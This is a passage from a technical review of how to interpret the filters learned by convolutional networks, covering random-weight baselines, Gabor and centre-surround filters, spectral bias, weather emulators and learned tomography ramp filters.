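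A layer can be frequency selective even without training. Saxe, Koh and colleagues, in *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning* (2011), argued that some networks with random kernels had recognised objects surprisingly well because certain combinations of convolution and pooling are frequency selective whatever the weights. The simplest case is a layer that squares a kernel's outputs and adds them up. By Parseval's theorem, which equates the sum of squares of a field with that of its transform up to a constant, the total is proportional to Σ |W(k)|² |x̂(k)|². Among inputs of equal energy, the wave at the peak of |W| therefore gives the largest response, and |W| has a peak even when the kernel is random.

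A statistic with a known value for random kernels is more useful than a label. *The Mechanics of CNN Filtering with Rectification* (2025) writes each 3×3 kernel as a sum of nine fixed patterns from the discrete cosine transform, a relative of the Fourier transform that uses only cosines. The three lowest patterns are a constant patch, a left-to-right ramp and a top-to-bottom ramp. In two image classifiers trained on the ImageNet photographs, VGG16 and ResNet50, these three hold 79 and 62 per cent of the energy (the sum of the squared weights). With independent random weights, each pattern would hold a ninth on average, and the three together 33 per cent, so training made these kernels smoother. The baseline depends on kernel size, and for a 5×5 kernel it is 4 per cent per pattern.

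### Trained, but by what?

Trained kernels can differ from random weights without reflecting the task. *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (2024) compared networks trained on ImageNet pictures with true labels to networks trained on the same pictures with random labels. The two groups learned different encodings overall but the same set of spatial filters. The random labels contained no useful information about scale, so the filters must have come from the pictures or from the training procedure.

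The starting weights also affect the learned filters. *Get rich quick* (2024) trained a small network on CIFAR-10 images with initial weights of different sizes, after enlarging its kernels from 3×3 to 15×15 to make their patterns easier to see. All the networks reached comparable accuracy, but those that started with small weights learned much smoother filters. Someone comparing only the kernels might have concluded that the networks had learned different tasks.

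For turbulence, the analogous control would be to train a closure on real flow fields paired with subgrid terms from other snapshots. If the kernels still became low-pass, that would be evidence about the flow fields, not about what the closure needs to compute.

### How much the labelling decides

A label also depends on choices made after training. K-means returns as many groups as the user asks for, even if the kernels don't form distinct groups. The cluster plot of Subel and colleagues has low-pass centres in its first row and high-pass centres in its eighth, and also includes band-pass and Gabor filters. Using fewer groups would have merged some of these types, and using more would have required more names. K-means would also produce tidy averages from random kernels, because it groups similar spectra before averaging them.

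K-means measures similarity by Euclidean distance, so Parseval's theorem applies to clustering as it did to the ranking of changed kernels. Grouping the complex transforms gives exactly the same groups as grouping the 25 raw weights. The Fourier transform can affect the result only if the analyst discards the phase and keeps the magnitude. Doing so puts a blur, its negative and a copy of the blur shifted by one grid point in the same group. This is reasonable for describing scales, but the three kernels have very different effects in the network. Unless the analyst also rescales the spectra to equal height, the groups will partly separate strong kernels from weak ones.

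When a kernel has several large peaks, a small change in its weights can also reverse its label under the largest-peak rule. The transfer function of the kernel [0.9, 0.1, 0.8] has magnitude 1.8 at the largest scale, 1.6 at the Nyquist limit and only 0.14 halfway between, so the rule labels it low-pass. If the centre weight changes from 0.1 to −0.1, the magnitudes at the largest scale and the Nyquist limit swap, and the rule labels the kernel high-pass. Both kernels would be better described as band-stop.

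Subel and colleagues added the word "Gabor" only in the published version of their study. They support it by noting that other researchers had found such filters in text recognition and in models of vision, but their main text reports no fit of a Gabor function to the kernels. Such a fit would also need a baseline, because a two-dimensional Gabor function with an elliptical envelope has eight adjustable numbers (height, orientation, frequency, phase, two widths and two position coordinates). Even a linear formula with eight free coefficients would account for about a third (8/25) of the variance of a random 5×5 kernel.

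### Experiments that change the kernels

To find out whether a filter matters, researchers have to alter it and check how the output changes. They have done this mostly in image networks, and the results depend heavily on whether they retrain the network afterwards. Altering a filter without retraining tests whether the existing network uses it, while retraining tests whether such a network needs it at all.

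*The Mechanics of CNN Filtering with Rectification* cut the 3×3 kernels of VGG16 and ResNet50 down to their lowest few patterns and measured a significant drop in accuracy. The researchers then retrained only the patterns they had kept. With three patterns per kernel, both networks recovered to more than 92 per cent of their original ImageNet accuracy.

The three-pattern version effectively deletes a class of filters, although the study doesn't describe it that way. A kernel made of a constant patch plus two ramps responds to the finest chequerboard only a ninth as strongly as to a constant field, because the ramps contribute nothing to either response, so its highest peak can never be in the corner of the frequency plane. The retrained networks therefore contained no 3×3 kernel that the peak rule would call high-pass, yet they kept most of their performance. The initial drop shows that the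 original networks had relied on the deleted parts, but the task mostly did not require them. Later layers, ReLU and pooling can presumably supply some of the missing detail.

Replacing kernels with ideal filters tests the labels more directly. When Sarwar and colleagues used fixed Gabor kernels in the first layer of their digit-recognition network, accuracy fell by 0.62 per cent. With fixed Gabor kernels in both convolution layers, it fell by 5.85 per cent. When they fixed half the kernels in the second layer and trained the other half, it fell by 1.14 per cent.

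This looks like evidence that Gabor filters suit early layers and fail in later ones, but the design allows another explanation. The second layer normally has 72 kernels, one for each pairing of six input channels with twelve outputs. The fixed version used only twelve, and applied each of them to all six channels before adding the results. By linearity,

Σ_i g_j ∗ x_i = g_j ∗ (Σ_i x_i),

so the layer in effect added its six input channels into one and filtered the total. It lost all ability to weight the channels differently. The higher error may come from that, and not from the shape of the filters.

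Networks that separate filtering from mixing avoid this confusion. In a depthwise-separable network, each spatial kernel acts on a single channel, and a 1×1 convolution then forms weighted sums of the channels at each point. Earlier work had reduced the learned spatial kernels of such networks to eight "master key filters" without major loss of performance. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) replaced those eight with idealised filters, which were discrete versions of Gaussian blurs and their derivatives, and froze them throughout a ConvNeXt network. The network performed almost as well as one with fully learned filters.

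Of these experiments, this one best supports the idea that a few standard filters can do the spatial processing in a trained network. It goes further than a list of classes because the eight filters are arrays with definite signs and positions, which a label like "band-pass" does not specify. The rest of the network was trained with these filters in place, so the experiment shows that they are sufficient for such a network, but not whether they are necessary.

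Frozen random kernels are the natural comparison. *The Power of Linear Combinations* (2023) left the spatial kernels of many image networks at their random starting values and trained everything else. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet fell short of normal training, but the gap was smaller in networks that place 1×1 convolutions after the spatial ones. The reason is a short identity. If the spatial kernels w_j all act on the same field x, and the 1×1 layer has weights c_j, then

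Σ_j c_j (w_j ∗ x) = (Σ_j c_j w_j) ∗ x.

The 1×1 layer forms a new kernel as a weighted sum of the old ones. Nine random 3×3 kernels are almost certain to be linearly independent, so with the right weights they can produce any 3×3 kernel, provided no ReLU comes in between. In a network of this kind, the labels of the spatial kernels are due to chance, because training changed only the mixing weights.

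A filter's shape can still affect how well a network performs. *Convolutional Neural Networks Do Work with Pre-Defined Filters* (2024) used 16 hand-picked kernels in every depthwise convolution and trained only how their outputs combine. Edge filters did better than fixed random kernels. They may be easier for training to combine, so their advantage doesn't show that an ordinary network learns them.

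The turbulence networks have no 1×1 layers, and a ReLU follows every convolution except the last. Their 5×5 kernels have to filter and mix channels at once, so the success of the eight filters and of the random ones does not carry over directly. The main texts of the turbulence and ocean studies do not report deleting or replacing any class of filters.

### What the re-trained kernels add

Subel and colleagues have a good answer to some of these objections because they argue mainly from how kernels changed when they re-trained a network on a new flow. A change is stronger evidence than a label because the old network provides a baseline. Of the twelve most-changed kernels shown for layer 2, eleven became low-pass. If each had a 30 per cent chance of being low-pass, as a random three-point kernel does, eleven or more of the twelve would be low-pass about once in 65,000 trials. The true rate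 for 5×5 kernels is probably different, and kernels from the same network are not independent, but chance is not a plausible explanation for so many low-pass kernels. The changed kernels in layer 10 were much less orderly, which is further evidence against chance.

Another explanation does not involve what the new flow requires. Gradient training changes each weight in proportion to a sum over grid points of the layer's error at each point times the input value at that weight's fixed offset from the point. If the input is smooth, neighbouring values are almost equal, so all 25 weights change by nearly the same amount. The change to the kernel is then nearly constant, and therefore low-pass, even if the target data are meaningless. This would fit the result with random image labels, and it might also explain layer 10 if the channels entering that layer are rougher than those entering layer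 2. Re-training layer 2 on mismatched pairs of flow and subgrid term would distinguish the two explanations.

Subel and colleagues also observed that a new low-pass kernel changed an activation only at large scales, as expected from its spectrum. The strength of this evidence depends on where they measured the activation, which their text gives as layer 2, directly after the changed kernel, but the figure caption gives as layer 10. If it was layer 2, the observation adds little, because the convolution theorem already implies that a low-pass change to a kernel has most of its effect at large scales, as long as small scales don't dominate the input and ReLU does little. The observation would be stronger evidence at layer 10, because no theorem guarantees that the effect would persist through eight more layers and their ReLUs.

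Darman and colleagues measured shifts of peaks towards lower wavenumbers, but random changes to the kernels would also produce many such shifts. Many kernels start with peaks in the corners of the frequency plane, which are already at the highest possible wavenumber, so those peaks can only move to a lower one. Peaks that start at the centre can only move up. A fair test therefore compares the observed balance of upward and downward shifts with the balance after random changes of the same size.

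### Tests for a particular network

The easiest test is to save the initial weights from several random starts and label them with the same code as the trained ones. If the proportions of the classes hardly differ, the labels provide little information about training. Training a second copy of the network on mismatched inputs and outputs then shows which of the remaining differences come from the task.

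Deleting a layer's low-pass kernels also removes the mean activation they transmit. Activations after ReLU are never negative, so each active channel has a positive mean, which high-pass kernels mostly block. Setting all the low-pass kernels to zero would therefore shift the next ReLU's input everywhere and probably damage the output at every scale, for reasons unrelated to scale selection. The experimenter should add the lost mean back through the biases. A fair control would remove randomly chosen kernels with the same total squared weight and apply the same correction. If the network uses its low-pass kernels to handle large scales, removing them should increase the error at low wavenumbers much more than the control does, and have less effect at high ones. Researchers have made comparable deletions of single frequencies in transformers trained on modular addition.

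Rotating kernels by 180 degrees would test whether the magnitude of their Fourier transforms is enough to explain what a network does. The rotation leaves the magnitude, and so the filter label, unchanged. Rotating every kernel in a network trained on periodic turbulence would do little harm, because it is equivalent to rotating the flow, applying the original network and rotating the output back. Rotating a random half of the kernels breaks this symmetry. If the output then becomes much less accurate, the network depends on phase relations that the labels omit. The size of the loss in accuracy would measure how much of the mechanism the low-pass, band-pass and high-pass labels miss.

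## Why trained networks acquire Gabor-like and low-pass filters

Image classifiers learned the same spatial filters from random labels as from correct ones, so the filters must have some cause other than correct labels. Researchers have tried to explain them by the statistics of natural images, the network's architecture, the symmetries of the task and the order in which gradient training removes errors. Each explanation covers some of the filters, and the explanations don't always predict the same ones.

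### Sparse codes for natural images

In 1946 the physicist Dennis Gabor showed that no signal can be sharply confined in both time and frequency. The same limit applies to a filter in space. Let Δn be the spread of the filter's energy in position and Δθ its spread in frequency, both measured as standard deviations. Then

Δn · Δθ ≥ 1/2.

A complex wave under a Gaussian window minimizes the product of the spreads in position and frequency. If the window has width σ, its energy has spread σ/√2 in position and 1/(σ√2) in frequency, so the product is 1/2. John Daugman extended the argument to two dimensions in 1985. He proposed that simple cells in the visual cortex, which respond to bars and edges at a particular place and angle, come close to this minimum. Gabor functions fitted measurements from cats well.

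The limit shows that Gabor filters are optimal by one criterion, but it doesn't explain why learning would produce them. It also holds exactly only for the complex filter, while cells and kernels have real weights. Other formulas also fit the cells, and *Unveiling the Unseen* (Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues, 2024) cites work in which derivatives of a difference of two Gaussians describe them more accurately than Gabor functions do.

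Bruno Olshausen and David Field supplied a learning process in *Emergence of Simple-cell Receptive Field Properties by Learning a Sparse Code for Natural Images* (1996). They modelled a small patch of a photograph, I(x), as a sum of learned patterns φ_i(x) with coefficients a_i, and minimised

E = Σ_x [I(x) − Σ_i a_i φ_i(x)]² + λ Σ_i S(a_i/s).

The first term is the squared difference between the patch and its reconstruction, summed over the pixels x. The second is a penalty on the coefficients. S is a function such as |a| or log(1 + a²), s sets the scale of the coefficients, and λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the reconstruction error. The penalty favours descriptions that use few patterns. For example, the coefficients 1 and 0 have the same sum of squares as two coefficients of about 0.71, but with S(a) = |a| and s = 1, the values of S add up to 1 for the first pair and about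 1.41 for the second.

Training alternates between finding the coefficients that minimise E for each patch, with the patterns fixed, and adjusting the patterns slightly to reduce the remaining error over many patches. The algorithm also has to control the size of the patterns, because otherwise they could grow tenfold while the coefficients shrank tenfold, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

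Most of the patterns learned from 16×16 patches of natural scenes were localised, oriented and band-pass, much like Gabor filters. This result depends on the sparsity penalty. With squared error alone and a limited number of patterns, the best choice is the principal components of the patches. These are close to Fourier waves that extend across the whole patch, because the statistics of photographs hardly depend on position. Representing an edge takes many such waves but only a few short, oriented patterns.

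Olshausen and Field also ran the algorithm on artificial images made of isolated pixels, gratings or Gabor functions, and it recovered those components each time. This control shows that the method does not produce Gabor filters from every kind of data. Networks trained on natural scenes with different objectives also learn Gabor-like filters. *Harmonics of Learning* (Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues, 2023) gives as examples classification, predicting the next video frame and favoring features that change slowly. Since the objectives differ, the images are the most likely common cause.

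The best-known example is AlexNet, the classifier with which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton won the 2012 ImageNet competition. Its first layer has 96 kernels of 11×11 pixels, which are wide enough to hold several stripes and so can resemble Gabor filters more closely than 5×5 kernels can. Many of the kernels are oriented waves of various frequencies, and others are coloured blobs. The network was too large for one graphics processor, so its designers split the layer between two. In every run, the kernels on one processor were mostly colourless and those on the other were mostly coloured. Image statistics can explain why both kinds exist, but their separation must come from how the designers divided the network.

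Researchers must run sparse coding on vorticity fields before they can use it to predict a turbulence closure's filters, because the structures in those fields differ from the edges in photographs. Sparse coding also explains little about later layers, which receive activations rather than images.

### What later layers build from Gabor units

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues catalogued the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google released in 2014, in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (2020). They classified 44 per cent of the 64 first-layer units as Gabor filters and 42 per cent as colour-contrast units. In *Zoom In* (2020) and *Curve Circuits* (2021), the same group traced the connections leading to units that respond to curves. Gabor units feed line detectors and crude curve detectors, which feed the final curve detectors a few layers later.

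The kernel connecting a crude curve detector to a final one has positive weights along an arc if the two detectors prefer the same orientation, and negative weights if they prefer opposite orientations. Curve detectors at other angles have a rotated version of this pattern.

A picture of such a kernel would not show this. The same 5×5 array affects a channel that marks horizontal lines differently from one that marks green patches, but its Fourier transform is the same in both cases. The researchers first had to establish what each incoming channel responds to. They then drew artificial curves, rotated them, and found that each detector's response fell as its neighbour's rose. Finally, they wrote a set of weights by hand, following their description of the mechanism, and the resulting units responded to curves much as the trained ones did.

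The hand-written weights show that the described mechanism is sufficient to detect curves, which labeling kernels could not show. They do not explain why the first layer contains Gabor filters, because the analysis takes those filters as given.

### Narrow layers and centre-surround filters

The filters a network learns depend on its architecture as well as on the statistics of its training images. In *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex*, Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues (2019) trained networks with 9×9 kernels to classify greyscale CIFAR-10 images, and varied the number of channels in the second layer, which represented the optic nerve. With 32 channels, that layer learned mostly oriented filters. With one, two or four, it learned centre-surround filters, which give the middle of a neighbourhood one sign and the ring around it the other, and oriented filters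 appeared in the next layer.

A one-dimensional example gives the filter class. Subtract the wide blur [1, 4, 6, 4, 1]/16 from the narrow blur [1, 2, 1]/4, and the result is

[−1, 0, 2, 0, −1]/16,

with the transfer function (sin²θ)/4. This is zero for a constant field and for the finest alternation, and largest halfway between, so the kernel is band-pass. In two dimensions, a difference of two round Gaussians passes a ring of frequencies, with no preferred direction.

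A narrow layer may avoid oriented filters because they discard information that later layers need. The derivative kernel [−1, 0, 1]/2, applied horizontally, removes every wave that varies only vertically, and if it is the only channel, later layers cannot recover those waves. A centre-surround filter weakens some scales but treats all directions alike, so later layers can still build detectors for any orientation. Lindsey and colleagues found that the oriented units drew on centre-surround units lined up along the preferred edge.

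They also tested whether the cause was the number of channels or the number of values passed on. When they gave every position its own filter but still limited the number of outputs, centre-surround filters appeared again. Without the narrow layer, adding noise to the images and penalising the activations did not produce these filters, although it had in an earlier model.

Lindsey and colleagues measured each filter through two layers by calculating how each pixel of a blank image affects a channel's activation. The first layer had no clear structure, and the centre-surround filters appeared only when the kernels of both layers combined. Labelling the first layer's kernels alone would therefore have missed these filters.

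The spatial kernels of depthwise-separable networks are much easier to interpret because they do not mix channels. Babaiee and colleagues trained a small network to compress over a million 7×7 kernels into one number each and then reconstruct them. The reconstructions fell into about ten types, mainly differences of Gaussians, their first and second derivatives, and crosses.

| Network | Kernels that matched a type |
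|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2 tiny | 97% |
| ConvNeXt tiny | 95% |
| HorNet tiny | 81% |
| MogaNet small | 79% |
| ConvMixer | 57% |

A kernel counted as a match if its cosine similarity with at least one of 10,000 reconstructed kernels was above 0.7. Fewer than one in 5,000 kernels with Gaussian random weights would match, because a 7×7 kernel still has 48 degrees of freedom after its mean is subtracted. These shapes are therefore much better evidence of learning than the low-pass and high-pass labels of small kernels, which often apply to random weights too.

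Subtracting the mean, however, sets a filter's transfer function to zero at zero frequency. The low-pass blur [1, 4, 6, 4, 1]/16 becomes roughly [−0.14, 0.05, 0.18, 0.05, −0.14], with a positive centre and a negative surround, so a plain blur and a true difference of Gaussians can end up in the same cluster. The later *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* did describe one of its eight representative filters as a Gaussian blob and another as a sharpening filter.

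The proportions of the types depended mainly on the architecture. They were similar in small and large versions of the same design and changed little with a larger set of training images. In a follow-up paper, *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues report that even deep filters remain general across domains and datasets.

One unusual type of filter shows the influence of the network's layout. Solid square kernels, placed off-centre in the 5×5 array, dominate a layer of EfficientNet-B4 that halves the grid, and they reappeared in two further training runs with different random starts. The halving may explain their shape, since a block four points wide would keep the finest alternation from aliasing and has to sit off-centre in a row of five. Babaiee and colleagues do not give this explanation, but it agrees with *Efficient CNN Architecture Design Guided by Visualization*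 (2022), which found that depthwise kernels in layers with a stride usually resemble Gaussian blurs. Low-pass filters are clearly useful in such layers, but the turbulence networks never shrink their grid, so their low-pass filters must have another cause.

Babaiee and colleagues saw no structure beyond the first layer in the kernels of ordinary networks such as VGG and ResNet. But an earlier measurement of energy in cosine patterns had shown that the kernels of VGG16 and ResNet50 are smoother than expected by chance. The difference may arise because an ordinary layer adds the results of many kernels to produce each output. These kernels can compensate for one another, so each one may look irregular even if their sum does not.

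### Symmetry and the Fourier basis

Marchetti and colleagues proved that under certain conditions a network has to learn Fourier waves, whatever its data. The theorem concerns invariance, meaning that a transformation of the input leaves the output exactly as it was. Its simplest case is a unit that reads a ring of N points and whose output depends only on

|Σ_n w[n] x[n]|,

with complex weights w[n]. Suppose that shifting the input around the ring never changes the output. Shifting the input has the same effect as shifting the weights the other way, so the original and shifted weights must give the same magnitude for every x. Two sets of weights can do that only if they differ by a constant phase:

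w[n + 1] = e^{iα} w[n].

The weights return to their starting value after N steps, so e^{iαN} = 1 and α = 2πk/N for some whole number k. The weights are therefore a Fourier wave, w[n] = w[0] e^{2πikn/N}.

The general theorem covers other symmetries, such as rotations, and replaces the waves with the corresponding basic patterns of each group of symmetries. It assumes the following:

- The group is finite, and the network is exactly invariant under all of it.
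- The weights are complex numbers.
- If two sets of weights of equal size compute the same function, they differ in each unit only by a phase, or by a unitary matrix for groups in which the order of operations matters.
- Each unit's weights form a surjective map. For shifts, this only means that they are not all zero.

The weights of different units form the full Fourier basis, rather than separate waves, only if they are also orthogonal and suitably scaled. A related result shows that approximate invariance and approximate orthogonality are enough to reconstruct the group's multiplication table.

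These conditions exclude most practical networks. With real weights, the only possible phases are 1 and −1, so the unit above could hold only a constant or an alternation. A pair of real units can avoid this limit if one holds a cosine, the other holds a sine, and their squares are added. For deep networks, the theorem applies to a complex-valued first layer with a smooth activation function, which rules out ordinary ReLU. Tests of the theory on three small groups, of six or eight elements, correctly recovered the multiplication tables. But the training loss explicitly rewarded orthogonal weights, so the experiment does not show that ordinary training would produce them.

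The theorem does not explain why a convolution layer learns particular kernels, because with any kernel the layer is shift-equivariant and the average of its output over the grid is shift-invariant. This does not contradict the theorem, because a shift exchanges the units at different positions instead of changing each unit's weights by a phase.

Marchetti and colleagues accept that their result does not cover Gabor filters, which are localised. The result fits networks whose weights span a whole cycle, such as those trained on modular addition. Scale-space theory, a mathematical account of how to represent an image at several scales, does lead to localised filters. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* cites derivations in which a set of axioms singles out Gaussian kernels and their derivatives as the first layer of a vision system. These kernels are close in shape to the filters in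 depthwise networks, but the axioms specify what a good first layer should contain and do not establish that gradient training will find it.

### Which errors training removes first

Spectral bias is the tendency of networks to learn low frequencies before high ones during training. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer ReLU network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50, using 200 points on a line. The network fitted the lower frequencies first, even when the higher ones had up to ten times the amplitude. After training, small random changes to the weights damaged the high frequencies much more than the low ones.

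To describe spectral bias, researchers usually write the remaining error as a sum of waves and track each wave's coefficient. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) defines the bias as faster decay of the low-frequency coefficients. For idealised shallow networks, *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) derives that the time to learn frequency k grows as k², so frequency 10 takes a hundred times as long as frequency 1.

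*Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, 2021) measured spectral bias in image classifiers, distinguishing the frequency of the learned function from the frequencies within an image. The two are related, since the bias was sensitive to the low frequencies that dominate natural images.

A similar calculation works for a kernel. Train a single linear kernel by gradient descent on squared error, and the error in its weights shrinks at a rate set by the covariance of the input patches. Wang and Pehlevan derive this for denoising, as part of a theory of diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Suppose that neighbouring input values have a correlation of 0.9, points two apart have 0.81, and all have variance 1. The three independent parts of a three-point kernel then learn at very different speeds:

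| Part of the kernel | Class | Rate | Error left when the low-pass error reaches 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 1.03, 1] | low-pass | 2.74 | 1% |
| [1, 0, −1] | band-pass | 0.19 | 73% |
| [1, −1.93, 1] | high-pass | 0.069 | 89% |

The low-pass part learns about 40 times faster than the high-pass part because smooth input contains little fine structure to learn from. This effect could make a re-trained turbulence kernel low-pass regardless of its target. Adding noise of variance 1 to the input raises every rate by 1, so the low-pass part then learns only about 3.5 times faster.

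Given enough time, however, all three errors vanish and the final kernel minimises the loss, regardless of the order of learning. The bias can explain a surplus of low-pass filters only if training stops early, or if it learns the high-pass parts so slowly that they stay near their starting values.

Even the order in which convolutional networks learn patterns is uncertain. Wang and Pehlevan predict that the time a diffusion model takes to reproduce a pattern is inversely proportional to the pattern's variance. Fully connected networks trained on artificial Gaussian data came close to the predicted exponent of 1, with values between 1.05 and 1.13. On photographs of faces, the exponents fell to 0.48 for patterns whose variance had to rise and 0.35 for those whose variance had to fall. In a convolutional U-Net, a common design for image generation, the exponent was about zero, so patterns of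 all sizes emerged nearly together. Early samples showed coherent small patches instead of blurred faces.

The order of learning depended largely on the number of channels. Networks with four channels learned the patterns slowly and in a clear order, while networks with 128 learned them all almost at once. Wang and Pehlevan suspect that the effect depends on the ratio of hidden channels to input channels. The turbulence networks of Subel and colleagues have 64 hidden channels for two inputs, a ratio of 32. If the finding carries over from image generation to turbulence closures, these networks may have a weak spectral bias.

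### Lost small scales in weather emulators

Weather emulators, networks that forecast the atmosphere by repeatedly taking their own output as input, often lose small-scale structure as the forecast runs on, and the energy at short wavelengths falls below that of the real atmosphere. In *Long-term Instabilities of Deep Learning-based Digital Twins of the Climate System* (2023), Chattopadhyay and Hassanzadeh argued that spectral bias keeps the networks from learning the small scales and that the resulting errors grow until the simulation breaks down. After they changed the time-stepping scheme and added a penalty on errors in the spectrum, the emulators remained stable for hundreds of simulated years.

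Blurring would happen even without spectral bias, because networks trained on squared error do best by hedging. Let the true field be cos(kx + δ), where δ is a phase error that nobody can predict, and let the forecast be b cos kx. If r is the average of cos δ and the average of sin δ is zero, the mean squared error is

½(1 − 2br + b²),

which is smallest at b = r. If δ is equally likely to lie anywhere between −90 and 90 degrees, r is 0.64, and the best forecast contains only 40 per cent of the wave's energy. Its error is 0.30, against 0.36 for a forecast with the correct amplitude. Meteorologists call this the double penalty, because a sharp eddy in the wrong place counts as an error both where it is and where it should have been. A displacement of 50 km shifts a small eddy by a larger part of its wavelength than a big one, so the small scales fade first.

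Subich, Husain and colleagues partly separated the two causes in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-driven Weather Forecasting* (2025). They fine-tuned GraphCast, a forecasting network from Google DeepMind, with a loss that counted errors in amplitude and errors in position separately. The finest scale that the forecasts represented properly improved from 1,250 km to 160 km. Since only the loss had changed, the original blurring cannot have come mainly from an inability to learn small scales.

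Another approach is to forecast a range of possible outcomes instead of their average. GenCast, the diffusion model that Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues described in *Probabilistic Weather Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2024), generates separate forecasts, each with realistic fine structure. ACE2.5-ERA5, the 2026 emulator of McGibbon and colleagues, uses random noise for the same purpose. A small storm in such a forecast may be in the wrong place, but smoothing it away no longer improves the model's score.

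### Fast layers and large scales

Subel and colleagues suggest that the fast-converging layer 2 of their turbulence network learns large scales and the slower layer 10 learns small ones. *Which Layer Is Learning Faster?* (Chen, Yuille and Zhou, 2023) provides some independent support. It reports that shallow layers converge faster and tend to learn the low-frequency parts of the target function, while deeper layers learn the high-frequency parts. But it too measures function frequency, not wavenumbers on a grid.

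However, a difference in speed alone would not produce this division. If layer 10 learned everything in the same order as layer 2 but ten times more slowly, then at any given moment it would have learned mostly large scales. The slower layer should therefore be more low-pass, which is the opposite of what Subel and colleagues observed.

When layers train together, a faster layer could still correct the large-scale errors first, leaving mainly small-scale errors for a slower one. This may happen when a network first trains, and it would fit the results of Chen, Yuille and Zhou. It cannot explain the results for layers 2 and 10, because Subel and colleagues re-trained those layers separately, so no faster layer was correcting the large-scale errors while layer 10 trained.

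Rougher input to layer 10 remains a more plausible cause, since it would give low-pass changes a smaller early advantage there. Researchers could test this by measuring the correlation between neighbouring activations entering each layer. They could also raise layer 10's learning rate until its loss falls as fast as layer 2's. If convergence speed explained the difference, layer 10 should then acquire low-pass kernels too.

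## Scientific problems whose correct filter is known in advance

In some scientific problems, unlike turbulence closure, theory gives the correct filter as a formula, so researchers can judge a trained filter by comparing it with the formula number by number. Even a perfect match is a discovery about training only if training found the filter in the data. The network's design may have allowed no other filter, or the researchers may have put the filter there before training began.

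### The ramp filter in tomography

A CT scanner sends X-rays through an object from many angles. Each detector reading is the total absorption along one line, and the readings from one angle form a projection p(s, φ), where s is the position on the detector and φ is the angle. The task is to recover the object f(x, y) from its projections.

The obvious method, back-projection, smears each projection back along its rays and adds up the results. *Deciphering scrolls with tomography* (2025), a training experiment in reading rolled-up documents, describes the resulting star-shaped artefacts, blurred background and softened edges.

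The Fourier slice theorem explains the blur. The one-dimensional transform of a projection equals the object's two-dimensional transform along a line through the centre of the frequency plane, at the same angle. Projections from many angles therefore fill the plane like the spokes of a wheel. A ring of radius ω has a circumference proportional to ω, but the same number of spokes cross every ring, so a sample far from the centre has to represent a larger area. Back-projection alone gives all samples equal weight and so exaggerates the large scales. The exact formula corrects this with a factor |ω|, which comes from writing the inverse Fourier transform in polar coordinates:

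f(x, y) = ∫₀^π ∫ |ω| P(ω, φ) e^{2πiωs} dω dφ, with s = x cos φ + y sin φ.

P is the transform of the projection. The factor |ω| is the ramp filter, and applying it before back-projection gives filtered back-projection.

A real detector has a finite number of pixels, which complicates the ramp near zero frequency. If the factor there is exactly zero, every filtered projection averages zero across the detector. But the true filtered projection has negative tails that extend past the detector's edges, so the part inside should average slightly more than zero. The mistake shifts the brightness of the whole image and hollows out uniform regions, an artefact called cupping. The standard remedy is the Ram-Lak filter of 1971, which starts from a kernel in space:

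h[0] = 1/4, h[n] = −1/(π²n²) for odd n, and 0 for other even n.

These weights add up to about 0.0004 instead of 0 when they are cut off after 255 points on each side. The correction is tiny compared with the response at the Nyquist limit, which is about 0.5, and it is almost entirely near zero frequency.

Würfl and colleagues wrote filtered back-projection as a neural network in 2016, but kept the filter fixed and trained only weights that compensate for missing angles. Syben, Stimpel and colleagues (2017), in *Precision Learning*, made the filter itself trainable. Their network computes

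x = Aᵀ F⁻¹ K F p,

where F is the Fourier transform, Aᵀ is back-projection and K holds one adjustable multiplier per frequency. Nothing else in the network changes during training.

They started K as a ramp, with the zero-valued part twice as wide as usual to make the cupping worse, and trained it for 20 passes over ten images of discs. On a disc, the mean absolute error was 0.235 with the starting filter, 0.023 with the learned one and 0.010 with Ram-Lak. (The text gives the first two as 23.5 and 2.3 per cent, but the table labels 0.235 and 0.023 as percentages.) On a scan of a pig's head, outside the training data, the learned filter had a mean error of 84 Hounsfield units, the standard scale of CT brightness, compared with 67 for Ram-Lak.

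This result shows that training can repair a known error near zero frequency. Syben and colleagues call it substantial evidence that a network will learn the right way to discretise the filter, but the filter started as the ramp, and training could hardly have changed most of it. Gradient descent corrects a multiplier faster when its frequency affects the image more strongly. For discs, the power of a projection falls on average as 1/ω³, and back-projection contributes another factor of 1/ω, so the speed of correction falls as 1/ω⁴. A multiplier at frequency 10 is corrected about 10,000 times more slowly than one at frequency 1. Starting from a flat filter would show whether training can produce the ramp. *PYRO-NN* (2019), which describes a software library for such networks, repeats the demonstration but also starts from the ramp.

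### When the scans contain noise

The ramp is the right filter for perfect data, but in real scans it amplifies noise because it strengthens the highest frequencies most. *Computed Tomography Reconstruction Algorithm Using Markov Random Field Model* (2026) lists the usual remedies, the Shepp–Logan and Hamming filters, which multiply the ramp by a curve that falls at high frequencies. Syben and colleagues predicted that training on noisy scans would produce similar filters.

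Fathi, Skorikov and van Leeuwen (2026), in *Data-Driven Filter Design for Flexible and Noise-Robust Tomographic Imaging*, trained filters on simulated scans of random circles at three noise levels. All the filters followed the ramp at low frequencies and fell below it at high ones. Filters trained on noisier scans fell below the ramp at a lower frequency.

This agrees with theory. Fathi and colleagues derive the best filter for images that have equal power at every frequency. If the images instead have a power spectrum S(ω) and the noise has variance σ², the same equation gives, in suitable units and without the regularisation term,

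H(ω) = |ω| S(ω) / (S(ω) + σ²|ω|).

With little noise, this is the ramp filter. Where noise dominates, it is close to S(ω)/σ², which falls with frequency because images of circles contain less power at finer scales.

The table gives the mean squared error in thousandths. A higher signal-to-noise ratio means less noise.

| Signal-to-noise ratio of the test scans | Standard filter | Filter trained at the same ratio | Filter trained at 30 dB |
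|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | 39 | 5.3 | 10.1 |
| 25 dB | 12 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| 30 dB | 4 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

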